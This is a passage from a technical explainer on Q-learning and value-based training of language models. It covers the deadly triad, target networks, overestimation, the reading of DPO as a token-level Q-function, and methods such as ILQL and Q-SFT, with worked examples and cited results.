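### How shared parameters break the guarantee

A table is out of the question for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and the theorem requires endless visits to every one. Developers instead use *function approximation*, in which a network with a limited number of parameters estimates all the values. An update then changes the parameters θ:

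$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big]\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The update moves the estimate for (s, a) towards the target as if the target were constant. But the target depends on the same parameters as the estimate, so it moves too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces its experiments with a well-known one-parameter example of what can go wrong. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Each state has only one action and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The network estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

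Let the discount factor be 0.9 and suppose that w is 1. The target for state 1 is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so state 1 looks undervalued and the update raises w. This also raises the value of state 2, and with it the target. In general, the gap between target and estimate is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, so each update from state 1 gives

$$w \leftarrow (1 + 0.8\alpha)\,w$$

The task contains no reward, but with a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. With a smaller learning rate, the estimates grow more slowly but still without bound.

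Three ingredients combine to cause this, and researchers call them the *deadly triad*. Taking away any one of them fixes the example:

- **Function approximation.** If each state had its own table entry, raising the estimate for state 1 would leave state 2 and the target where they were.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the observed total reward, it would always be 0 and w would shrink.
- **Off-policy data.** An update from state 2 changes w by −0.4αw, so updates from state 2 counteract those from state 1. A learner that followed the process would spend nearly all its time in state 2, and w would shrink. It grows only if more than a third of the updates come from state 1.

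*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain two contrasting results from the 1990s. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, using bootstrapping and a neural network. It succeeded because its data came from the policy it was evaluating. Baird's 1995 counterexample has only six states but adds off-policy data, and its parameters grow without limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports that later work found the same problem with neural networks, even after some pre-training of their internal representations, which matters for language models because they always start from pre-training.

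### How often it happens

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the deep Q-network (DQN) diverges, since it had learned to play many Atari games despite combining all three ingredients. They ran 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million, but they usually came back down, and they did not grow without bound in any run.

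The same study varied each ingredient. Impossible values became rarer with multi-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping, and more common when sampling strongly favoured transitions with large errors, which makes the data more off-policy. The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, but larger networks were less stable. All of these networks were tiny compared with language models, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

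Recent theory is also more favourable to *linear* Q-learning, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) built on a 2024 result by Meyn and proved that the unmodified algorithm's estimates stay bounded if the learner chooses some actions at random and the rest with probabilities that favour higher estimates. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the strength of this preference has to adapt to the size of the weights. Bounded estimates can still be wrong. The result also requires the learner to keep collecting data using its current estimates, so it doesn't cover training on a fixed dataset, and it doesn't extend to neural networks.

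### Target networks

DQN uses two devices to steady its learning. *Experience replay* stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. A *target network* is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the target and stays frozen for many updates before the learner refreshes it. With this copy, whose parameters are written θ̄, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

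Between updates to the target network, Q-learning is an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target function. The methods with target networks were the most stable in the Atari experiments.

A target network doesn't prevent divergence, though. In the two-state example with updates only from state 1, a frozen copy with w = 1 gives a fixed target of 1.8, and w settles there. The next copy gives a target of 3.24 and the one after that 5.83, so the estimates keep growing with each refresh.

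Whether a target network helps therefore depends on the features and the data. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that, if both meet certain conditions, linear Q-learning converges when the interval between refreshes is long enough. The two-state example violates those conditions. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a linear version that also truncates the estimates, which makes it always stable, although some error remains if the features cannot represent the true values.

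In the experiments of *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), which used tabular Q-learning with a constant learning rate, short intervals between target updates sometimes failed entirely. Medium intervals gave fast progress that then levelled off, and long intervals worked but were slow.

### Overestimation and fixed datasets

The max in the target causes a different error, overestimation, which occurs even when values are stored in a table. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is −1 a quarter of the time, when both are too low, and +1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is 0.998. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of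 tokens, so the max is taken over many estimates that could be too high.

*Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average in the example falls to 0. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect of this correction separately from that of a frozen target, and found that it cut the share of runs with impossible values from 61% to 33%.

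Overestimation is worse in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. Suppose the data for some state contain only one action, which earned 0.6, and the network estimates that an untried action is worth 2. The max uses the estimate of 2, and the update passes it back to every state that leads there. An online learner would soon try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024), a paper on Q-learning for language models, describes the result as a policy that selects actions outside the data, with unpredictable consequences.

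Conservative methods deal with this by deliberately underestimating, typically by adding a penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the dataset relative to those it contains. In the example, the policy would stop choosing the untried action only once its value fell below 0.6. The drawback is that the learner also passes over untried actions that really are better. It is hard to judge from the dataset alone how strong the penalty should be, because the data can't show which guesses about untried actions were right.

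### Minimising the Bellman error directly

The instability arises because Q-learning ignores the effect of each update on its own target. *Bellman residual minimisation* takes that effect into account. It treats the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation as a loss and adjusts the parameters on both sides to reduce it. In the two-state example, the gap for state 1 is 0.8w, and a gradient step on half its square gives

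$$w \leftarrow (1 - 0.64\alpha)\,w$$

On the same data, w now shrinks to the correct value of 0. Baird proposed this approach alongside his counterexample. It converges reliably because it is gradient descent on a single loss. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that it can converge to a different answer from the one Q-learning is meant to find. It also tends to be slow.

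Randomness creates a further difficulty. The Bellman equation concerns the *average* target, but each transition supplies only one random target. For a target T,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - T)^2\big] = \big(Q - \mathbb{E}[T]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(T)$$

The loss should contain only the first term on the right. When T contains the learner's own estimates, the learner can also lower the loss by reducing the variance, making the possible next states look more alike than they are.

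For example, suppose that a sales agent sends an offer. Half of customers reply with interest and then buy, for a reward of 1, and the others decline, for a reward of 0. The true values are 0.5 for the offer, 1 for an interested reply and 0 for a refusal. The values that minimise the single-sample loss are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because they split one error of 0.5 into two errors of 0.25, which have a smaller sum of squares. Collecting more data would not correct these values, and neither would storing a separate value for each state in a table.

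Estimating the correct gradient requires two independent samples of the next state from the same state and action, a requirement known as the *double-sampling problem*. A simulator can be reset to draw the second sample, but a real customer's first response to an offer can be observed only once.

The problem disappears when the next state is certain, because the variance is then zero. The next state is certain when a model writes a single response token by token, and *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for language models. The problem returns whenever a user or tool replies unpredictably.

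### Moving and fixed targets

Q-learning fits its estimates to targets that change as the estimates change. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that this instability is one reason developers have rarely used value-based methods on language models. Hong and colleagues similarly cite work that attributes Q-learning's disappointing results with large networks to moving targets. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because the judgements and the reference policy stay the same. Every update therefore reduces the same loss, although a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better policy.

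But the DPO loss does not penalize disagreement between estimates at successive steps. Q-learning reduces this disagreement, which lets it combine separate experiences. In the task with actions a and b, suppose that in the only recorded attempt through a, the learner chose a worthless action in the middle state. A separate record starts in the middle state and shows the action that earns a reward of 1. Q-learning raises the value of the middle state, then that of a, and eventually ranks a above b, although no recorded attempt through a earned a reward.

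A judge who compared the two complete attempts would prefer b, with its reward of 0.5, and each DPO update on that pair would lower the probability of a relative to b. A second comparison in the middle state would teach the policy to choose the better action there. If the policy's probabilities in the two states are separate, the loss would not update the choice between a and b to reflect that improvement.

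## Whether a preference-trained policy is a Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q\** that a model trained with DPO represents an optimal Q-function over tokens, even though the training uses neither Bellman targets nor a critic. Rewards and Q-values differ when each token is an action, so their argument starts from an equation that links the two under the KL penalty.

### The soft Bellman equation

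The soft Bellman equation is the version of the Bellman equation with the smoothed maximum that a KL penalty requires:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

Here s′ is the text s with the token a added, and V is zero once the response has ended. When β is close to zero, V(s) is close to the highest Q-value of any token the reference policy might choose. When β is very large, it is close to the reference policy's average Q-value. The optimal policy is

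$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token, and the right side is its advantage. (V subtracts the expected penalty for the choice made at s, which Q leaves out. Rafailov and colleagues also fold the reference policy's log-probability into Q, which leads to the same policy.)

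*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives V by working backwards from the last token, for the case where the reward R comes at the end. In any state, e^(V/β) is the average of e^(R/β) over completions sampled from the reference policy. Multiplying the optimal token probabilities together gives exactly the optimal distribution over whole responses, so the token-level problem and the one-action problem have the same solution.

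### How the intermediate values cancel

The Bellman equation can be turned round to give the reward of each token, r = Q(s,a) − V(s′). Adding these rewards over a response of T tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big]$$

The second step only regroups the terms. Each intermediate value moves from one token's bracket to the next token's, V(s₀) is added and subtracted, and the value of the final state is zero. Every bracket on the right is now an advantage, so

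$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Two responses to the same prompt share V(s₀), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. V(s₀) equals β log Z(x), the term that cancels in the original derivation, and the result is the same DPO loss.

### A two-token example

Suppose that a response has two tokens, each of which is either a or b. The reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and β = 1. The reward comes only after the second token: 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. Working backwards,

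$$V(\text{a}) = \log(0.5e^2 + 0.5e^0) = 1.43, \qquad V(\text{b}) = \log(0.5e^1 + 0.5e^1) = 1$$

$$V(\text{start}) = \log(0.5e^{1.43} + 0.5e^{1}) = 1.24$$

| Response | Reward | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of second token | Sum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| ab | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 | 0.07 |
| ba | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
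| bb | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.20 |

Each sum is the true reward minus 1.24. In the response aa, the first token has an implicit reward of 0.19, although the true reward comes only after the second. Both openings lead to an average reward of 1 if the reference policy finishes the response. But a is the better opening for the optimal policy, which usually follows it with another a.

The rewards 0.19 and 0.57 need not match what a judge thought of each token. If the first token instead earned 1.43 for a or 1 for b, and the second earned 0.57 in aa, −1.43 in ab and nothing after b, the totals, preferences and optimal policy would be the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards are equivalent in this sense if they differ only by the change in some function of the state from before each token to after it. DPO's implicit rewards are the one version in which every state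 has a value of zero. Comparisons of finished responses cannot determine which version is the real one.

### Logits as Q-values

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that the optimal logits under a KL penalty are the reference policy's logits plus Q/β. At the start of the example, the optimal policy adds 1.43 to the logit of a and 1 to that of b, which raises the probability of a from 0.50 to 0.61.

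Adding 5 to both logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so they show how much better one next token is than another, but not the value of the state. If all the reward comes at the end, however, the implicit rewards of the tokens written so far add up to V(now) − V(start). After the first a, for example, they add up to 1.43 − 1.24 = 0.19. A developer could use this running total to see whether the response's prospects had improved since the prompt.

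The same reading applies to *proxy tuning*, in which developers steer a large model with a small one. They divide the small model's token probabilities after preference training by its probabilities before, raise this ratio to a power, and multiply the large model's token probabilities by the result. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding the small model's advantages to the large model's logits.

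### An identity that holds for every language model

One objection to calling a DPO-trained model a Q-function is that every language model is one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. We can therefore take any model's logits as Q, even those of a network with random weights, and define the reward of each token as Q(s,a) − V(s′). The logits are then optimal for that reward.

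*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule of probability to derive a correspondence between the two kinds of model, which is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. The chain rule holds for any distribution over texts, so the correspondence does not depend on how the model was trained. *LC-ERD* (2026) applies this correspondence to pretrained models without any preference data and interprets the resulting reward as a measure of logical consistency. But the construction guarantees only that the model's behaviour, including its habitual mistakes, is optimal for this reward.

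In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether log-ratios of this general form track success. They showed gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a helpful explanation of a mathematics problem and then an incorrect one, and compared the probabilities it gave to each token of a solution. The resulting score ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Training that used such token scores reached 24–34% accuracy, against 64% for training on final outcomes alone. In a separate biology task, where the model saw the correct answer, the scores separated right from wrong well (81–92%) and training with them helped. None of these models learned from preference pairs, so the study does not test DPO, but it does show that a log-ratio with the right form is not necessarily an estimate of value.

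The reply is that DPO adjusts the logits until the total rewards they imply explain the judges' choices, so the claim gets its content from the comparisons, not from the identity. This also explains why DPO can be a Q-function and still fail to combine separate experiences as Q-learning does. Q-learning is given the reward, so Q(s,a) and r + V(s′) can differ, whereas DPO's reward is whatever makes them equal. If a DPO policy undervalues a good opening, the implicit reward for that opening is low and the two sides remain equal. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call DPO an *inverse* Q-learning algorithm.

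### What the argument assumes

The cancellation requires each action to determine the next state, as it does when a model writes a single response. If a user or a tool replied between two actions, Q would contain an average over possible replies, and the value of the actual reply would not cancel. The one-to-one correspondence also requires that the process never return to an earlier state. Text generation meets this condition because every token makes the text longer.

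For V(start) to cancel, both responses must also start from the same prompt, and the loss must add up the token rewards. Some losses average them instead. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging leaves a remainder, which is V(start)/200 for responses of 100 and 200 tokens. The paper approximates this remainder with a constant.

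The responses must also be complete, because the value at the end is zero only if nothing follows. After one token in the example, there has been no reward for either a or b, so the only reason to prefer a is the value of what comes next. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on openings of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as training on complete responses if the preferences between openings take these values into account. Judges have usually compared only complete responses, so the truncation method described earlier reuses their labels. When a reward model scored the pairs, shortening the longer response preserved the ranking in 91–98% of them, depending on the dataset and model.

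The argument also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to summed rewards. Using a sum is not itself restrictive, because the state contains all the text so far, so a reward on the last token can express any judgement of the whole response. For text, it also makes no difference whether people judge how good the decisions were or how much reward they produced. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* that the two assumptions give the same preference probabilities, because a response's advantages add up to its total reward minus a starting value that both responses share. The logistic formula is harder to defend. When preferences form a cycle, no reward fits them exactly, and the trained policy can at best be the Q-function of the reward that fits most closely.

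A more practical difficulty is that the comparisons may not cover every choice the policy makes. Suppose that judges compare only aa with ab. Their choices indicate what the policy should do after the first a. But both responses begin with a, so training could cut the probability of that first a from 0.5 to 0.1, for an implicit reward of −1.61, without changing the loss. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that DPO lacks the deliberate pessimism that offline reinforcement learning normally uses to handle such gaps. Their method favours rewards under which even the best policy would score modestly. In practice, this adds a term to the DPO loss that keeps probability on the outputs of a fixed policy.

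The model must also be able to represent the optimum and generalise towards it. In principle, a policy that can assign any probabilities can express any reward up to the equivalence described above, but a real network shares its parameters between texts. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters both as implicit reward models and as ordinary ones, with the same data and loss. The implicit reward models were less accurate than the ordinary ones on paraphrased or translated responses, because they depended more on the exact tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response can even lower that of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit reward models did as well or better.

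Another experiment in the same study shows that a model can rank responses correctly but be unable to generate correct ones. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer closed routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, yet the model could not generate a single correct route. This is consistent with the theory, which allows a policy to be optimal under a KL penalty and still be bad. With β = 1, a model can achieve a reward margin of 1 without making correct responses more than 2.7 times as likely, which is no use if they were nearly impossible to begin with.

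Log-ratios equal optimal advantages only at the minimum of the loss, and that minimum may not exist. If the dataset has only one label for the pair aa and ab, for instance, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows beyond its true value of 2. The implicit rewards then depend on when training stops. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that the set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed considerably during training. Their method weights tokens partly by the size of these rewards. In one run, only 34% of the tokens in the most heavily weighted fifth early in training were still in that fifth at the end.

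### Evidence on credit assignment

If the argument holds well enough in practice, training on whole responses should teach the model which tokens matter. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position. The implicit rewards of the tokens in both errors stood out, while those of the other tokens barely changed. Two other examples, one with an invented knee injury and one with an invented iPhone, gave similar results.

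They present this as a qualitative test, and other researchers' examples are less favourable. Chen and colleagues found that in answers to arithmetic word problems, the largest implicit rewards fell on line breaks, while key figures such as "$7" received little reward. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a response pair in which the rewards are nearly uniform, although they do mark some wrong tokens. These are also single examples, from researchers proposing alternatives. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the noise in the rewards comes from an early stage of training and fades later.

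A log-ratio between two related policies may pick out relevant tokens whether or not it estimates future reward, so it is unclear what a localised pattern would prove. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) finds such a pattern in a model without any DPO training. When a prompt told Llama 3.1 8B that a user preferred mornings, the changes in log-probability were concentrated on the tokens related to that preference.

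Chen and colleagues concluded that the same network should not both generate text and evaluate it. They trained a separate model on preference pairs, read Q-values from its logits, and used these to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Compared with using a reward model that scored only finished answers, this improved accuracy on mathematics by 5.9 points with PPO and 4.7 with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic, but the results suggest that preferences between whole responses contain usable information about individual tokens.

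### Search with the policy's own probabilities

The Q-function reading also makes a prediction about search. Suppose that a developer wants the best partial response, counting the reward so far, the value of the state it has reached, and β times its log-probability under the reference policy. By the same cancellation, this total is

$$\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + V(s_{\text{end}}) = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$$

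The starting value is the same for every candidate, so the best partial response is the one to which the optimal policy assigns the highest probability, and a separate value network would not improve the choice.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most likely ones at each step. They used 256 held-out Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the ones people had preferred. Keeping five candidates, or beams, improved the win rate by 10–15% over the ordinary policy, similar to published gains from search with a separate value function. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer. In one case with 20 beams, the model finished its summary, then began copying the original post.

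The researchers attribute the decline to over-optimization, where a more extensive search finds more of the errors in a learned reward. A model trained with PPO showed the same pattern, but its performance peaked at two beams. The theory also applies to that model, since PPO optimizes the same objective. The initial gain is weaker evidence for the Q-function reading, because more likely text may be better for other reasons. Running the same search on the model before preference training would help separate the two explanations.

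### Token-level versions of DPO

Since deriving DPO over tokens leaves its loss unchanged, methods that go by the name of token-level DPO have to change something else.

Zeng and colleagues' method, TDPO, scores a token by how well the *reference* policy would continue after it, whereas the optimal Q-value is based on how the improved policy would continue. In the two-token example, both openings are worth 1 by this measure, so TDPO's ideal policy would choose each with equal probability instead of favouring a by 61 to 39. TDPO's loss adds a term for each token, the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, to stop the policy from drifting much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a dialogue dataset, the second version of TDPO reached 67% accuracy, compared with 59% for DPO, and its responses were more varied.

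Li, He and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce this advantage in *2D-DPO*. On Arena-Hard, TDPO won 25.9% of comparisons and DPO won 29.4% with Qwen2-7B-Instruct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TDPO won 23.4% and DPO won 25.9%. Their own method has GPT-4 rate each sentence on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and multiplies the implicit rewards of the sentence's tokens by the result. It won 30.3% with Qwen2 and 27.0% with Llama-3. These leads over DPO are smaller than the margin of error of about two points, even though GPT-4's ratings gave the method extra information.

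Se-DPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no outside ratings. It gives more weight to tokens with a large implicit reward, and a small network learns to adjust for positions where the reference policy was uncertain, since log-ratios are noisier there. This amounts to using a different β for each token, so the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly, because the two responses pass through different states once they diverge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one of two sets of preference labels, Se-DPO had a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO, and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.2%. But on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, it scored 6.9 out of 10, compared with DPO's 8.2. A more recent method, *TLRS-DPO* (2026), keeps the ordinary loss and adds a correction based on a risk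 score for each token.

Even with well-weighted tokens, a loss on total implicit rewards can be low when the rewards of two responses separate only near the end, too late to guide the choice of an opening. To find out when real responses diverge in quality, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had a model complete each opening several times, and scored the completions with a reward model. This method estimates the value of a partial response directly, but it takes a lot of compute. The gap between preferred and rejected responses appeared within the early tokens and then grew more and more slowly, so much of what the judges responded to was settled near the beginning.

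## Value-based training of language models

Unlike DPO, value-based training starts with rewards from a reward model, a program or an environment, and has to find Q-values that agree with them. Q-learning's ability to combine old experiences suits language models in principle, but developers have mostly used DPO and policy gradients. The best-known value-based methods for language models each address a different reason why Q-learning scaled poorly.

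### Why Q-learning scaled poorly

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of untried actions. This is a particular problem for language models, because a recorded text shows only one of roughly 50,000 possible tokens at each position. Trying out more tokens does not easily solve it. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* that rewards in text generation are so sparse that a policy learning by trial and error can get stuck where every attempt earns no reward.

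The reward also usually comes only after the last token. With one-step targets, it affects the estimate for the first token only after it has propagated back through the estimates for all the later ones.

The architecture is another obstacle. The last layer of a language model, its *head*, turns an internal vector into a score for each token. Q-learning methods usually add a new head for values and start it from random weights. Hong and colleagues argue that this keeps the internal representations from pretraining but discards the probabilities, which already contain much knowledge about which words make sense where. The new head must also learn from Q-learning targets that change during training, whereas in pretraining the target is always the next word of a fixed text.

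### ILQL: values from recorded tokens only

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) deals with the untried tokens by leaving them out of the target. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, gave GPT-2 separate heads for Q and V and trained them on a fixed dataset with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[\bar Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(\bar Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

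Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. The second loss, called an *expectile* loss, gives weight τ to recorded tokens whose Q-value is above V and weight 1 − τ to those below. Suppose that in some state nine recorded tokens in ten have a Q-value of 0 and the tenth has a Q-value of 1. With τ = 0.5, V settles at the average, 0.1. With τ = 0.9 it settles at 0.5, and with τ = 0.99 at 0.92. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the Q-value of the best recorded token, using only the Q-values of recorded tokens.

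The method needs both functions because the outcome of a conversation depends on chance as well as on the model's choices. Q averages over the other speaker's possible replies, and V then gives more weight to the best of the model's own options. If V gave more weight to the best outcomes directly, it would overestimate the value of a weak sales pitch because an occasional customer was going to buy anyway.

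ILQL doesn't train a new policy. When the model writes, it takes a copy that imitates the data, π_D, and tilts its probabilities by the advantage:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_D(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, although ILQL's Q leaves out the penalty. Unrecorded tokens can still cause errors at this stage, because the imitating model gives many of them a small probability and their Q-values may be badly wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore added a small cross-entropy term that raises the Q-value of each recorded token relative to the others. When they instead trained a policy on advantage-weighted data, the results were slightly worse and far more sensitive to the settings.

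The ILQL paper uses film reviews to illustrate the purpose of bootstrapping. In its example, good reviews usually begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that averages the rewards following each opening will avoid "wasn't", but ILQL can value that opening by its best continuation.

In the main dialogue test, the model asked questions about a hidden image and lost a point for every turn until a program could identify the image from the answers. Two harder versions also deducted two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no", and the stricter of the two did the same for other uninformative replies. The table gives average total rewards, where higher is better. The single-step method learns the values of the policy that produced the data, then uses them to make higher-valued outputs more likely.

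| Method | Basic reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best data | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

Value learning did not improve on imitation for the basic reward, where the data were already close to optimal. It improved results a lot for the other two rewards, but most of that improvement came from using value estimates at all, and bootstrapping added a smaller part. ILQL also took about twice as long to train as imitation, and it kept three transformers in memory during training and two when generating text.

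### What the early benchmarks found

*LMRL Gym* compared ILQL with Monte Carlo values on a wider range of tasks. A Monte Carlo method fits its estimates to the total reward that followed each token, so its targets don't change during training. The scores below are scaled so that the dataset average is 50 and the best possible result is 100.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation of the best data | Monte Carlo values | ILQL |
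|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Text navigation, location shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| 20 Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL nearly solved the maze, where many recorded routes cross and a learner can combine the good parts of different routes. It did worse than the simpler method in all three dialogue tasks. According to the benchmark paper, this may be because bootstrapping is harder to scale when the text is complex. The dialogues may also have offered fewer opportunities to combine parts of different examples. None of the trained models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

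Sodhi and colleagues suggest a reason of that second kind. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, the data already contains the full path to any good ending it includes, and there are no crossing paths to join. They suspect that writing dialogue responses has this structure.

*LMRL Gym* and the study by Sodhi and colleagues are more favourable to offline reinforcement learning than Hong and colleagues suggest when they cite both as evidence that it does not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning. ILQL scored above plain imitation on every task in *LMRL Gym*, though only barely in chess. Sodhi and colleagues reported a clear improvement, though mostly from methods that don't use Q-learning. They trained a small model on customer-service conversations and counted how often its response was close in meaning to the human agent's. Imitating only the best responses raised this rate from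 27.6% to 30.7%. A Decision Transformer, which learns to write responses of a requested quality, raised it to 32.1%. They found ILQL more useful for ranking responses that another model had written, where it raised the rate from 25.1% to 28.5%, the best result on that dataset. These early results therefore favour learning from rewards over plain imitation, but support bootstrapping much less strongly.

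### Q-SFT: the Bellman target as a weight

Hong and colleagues designed Q-SFT to keep the pretrained head. It trains the model's token probabilities to act as value estimates, using a loss close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Developers first train one copy of the model to imitate the data, which gives π_D. A second copy, p, trains on the same tokens, but each recorded token carries a weight equal to its Bellman target:

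$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_D(a'\mid s')}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q-SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[w \log p(a\mid s) + \sum_{a'\neq a} \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\log p(a'\mid s)\right]$$

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of p, and |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary. Rewards are scaled so that no total reward exceeds 1. Training on a token with a weight of 1 is exactly the same as fine-tuning, while a weight of 0 shifts the token's probability to all the others in equal shares.

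Suppose the recorded speakers chose token A 50% of the time, with a target of 0.5, and token B 1% of the time, with a target of 1. Ignoring the tiny leftover shares, the loss is lowest when p is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for B. Each probability is the token's value multiplied by how often the token occurs, which is why the target for the previous token divides by π_D.

The theoretical result is that the learned probabilities are conservative estimates of the optimal Q-values:

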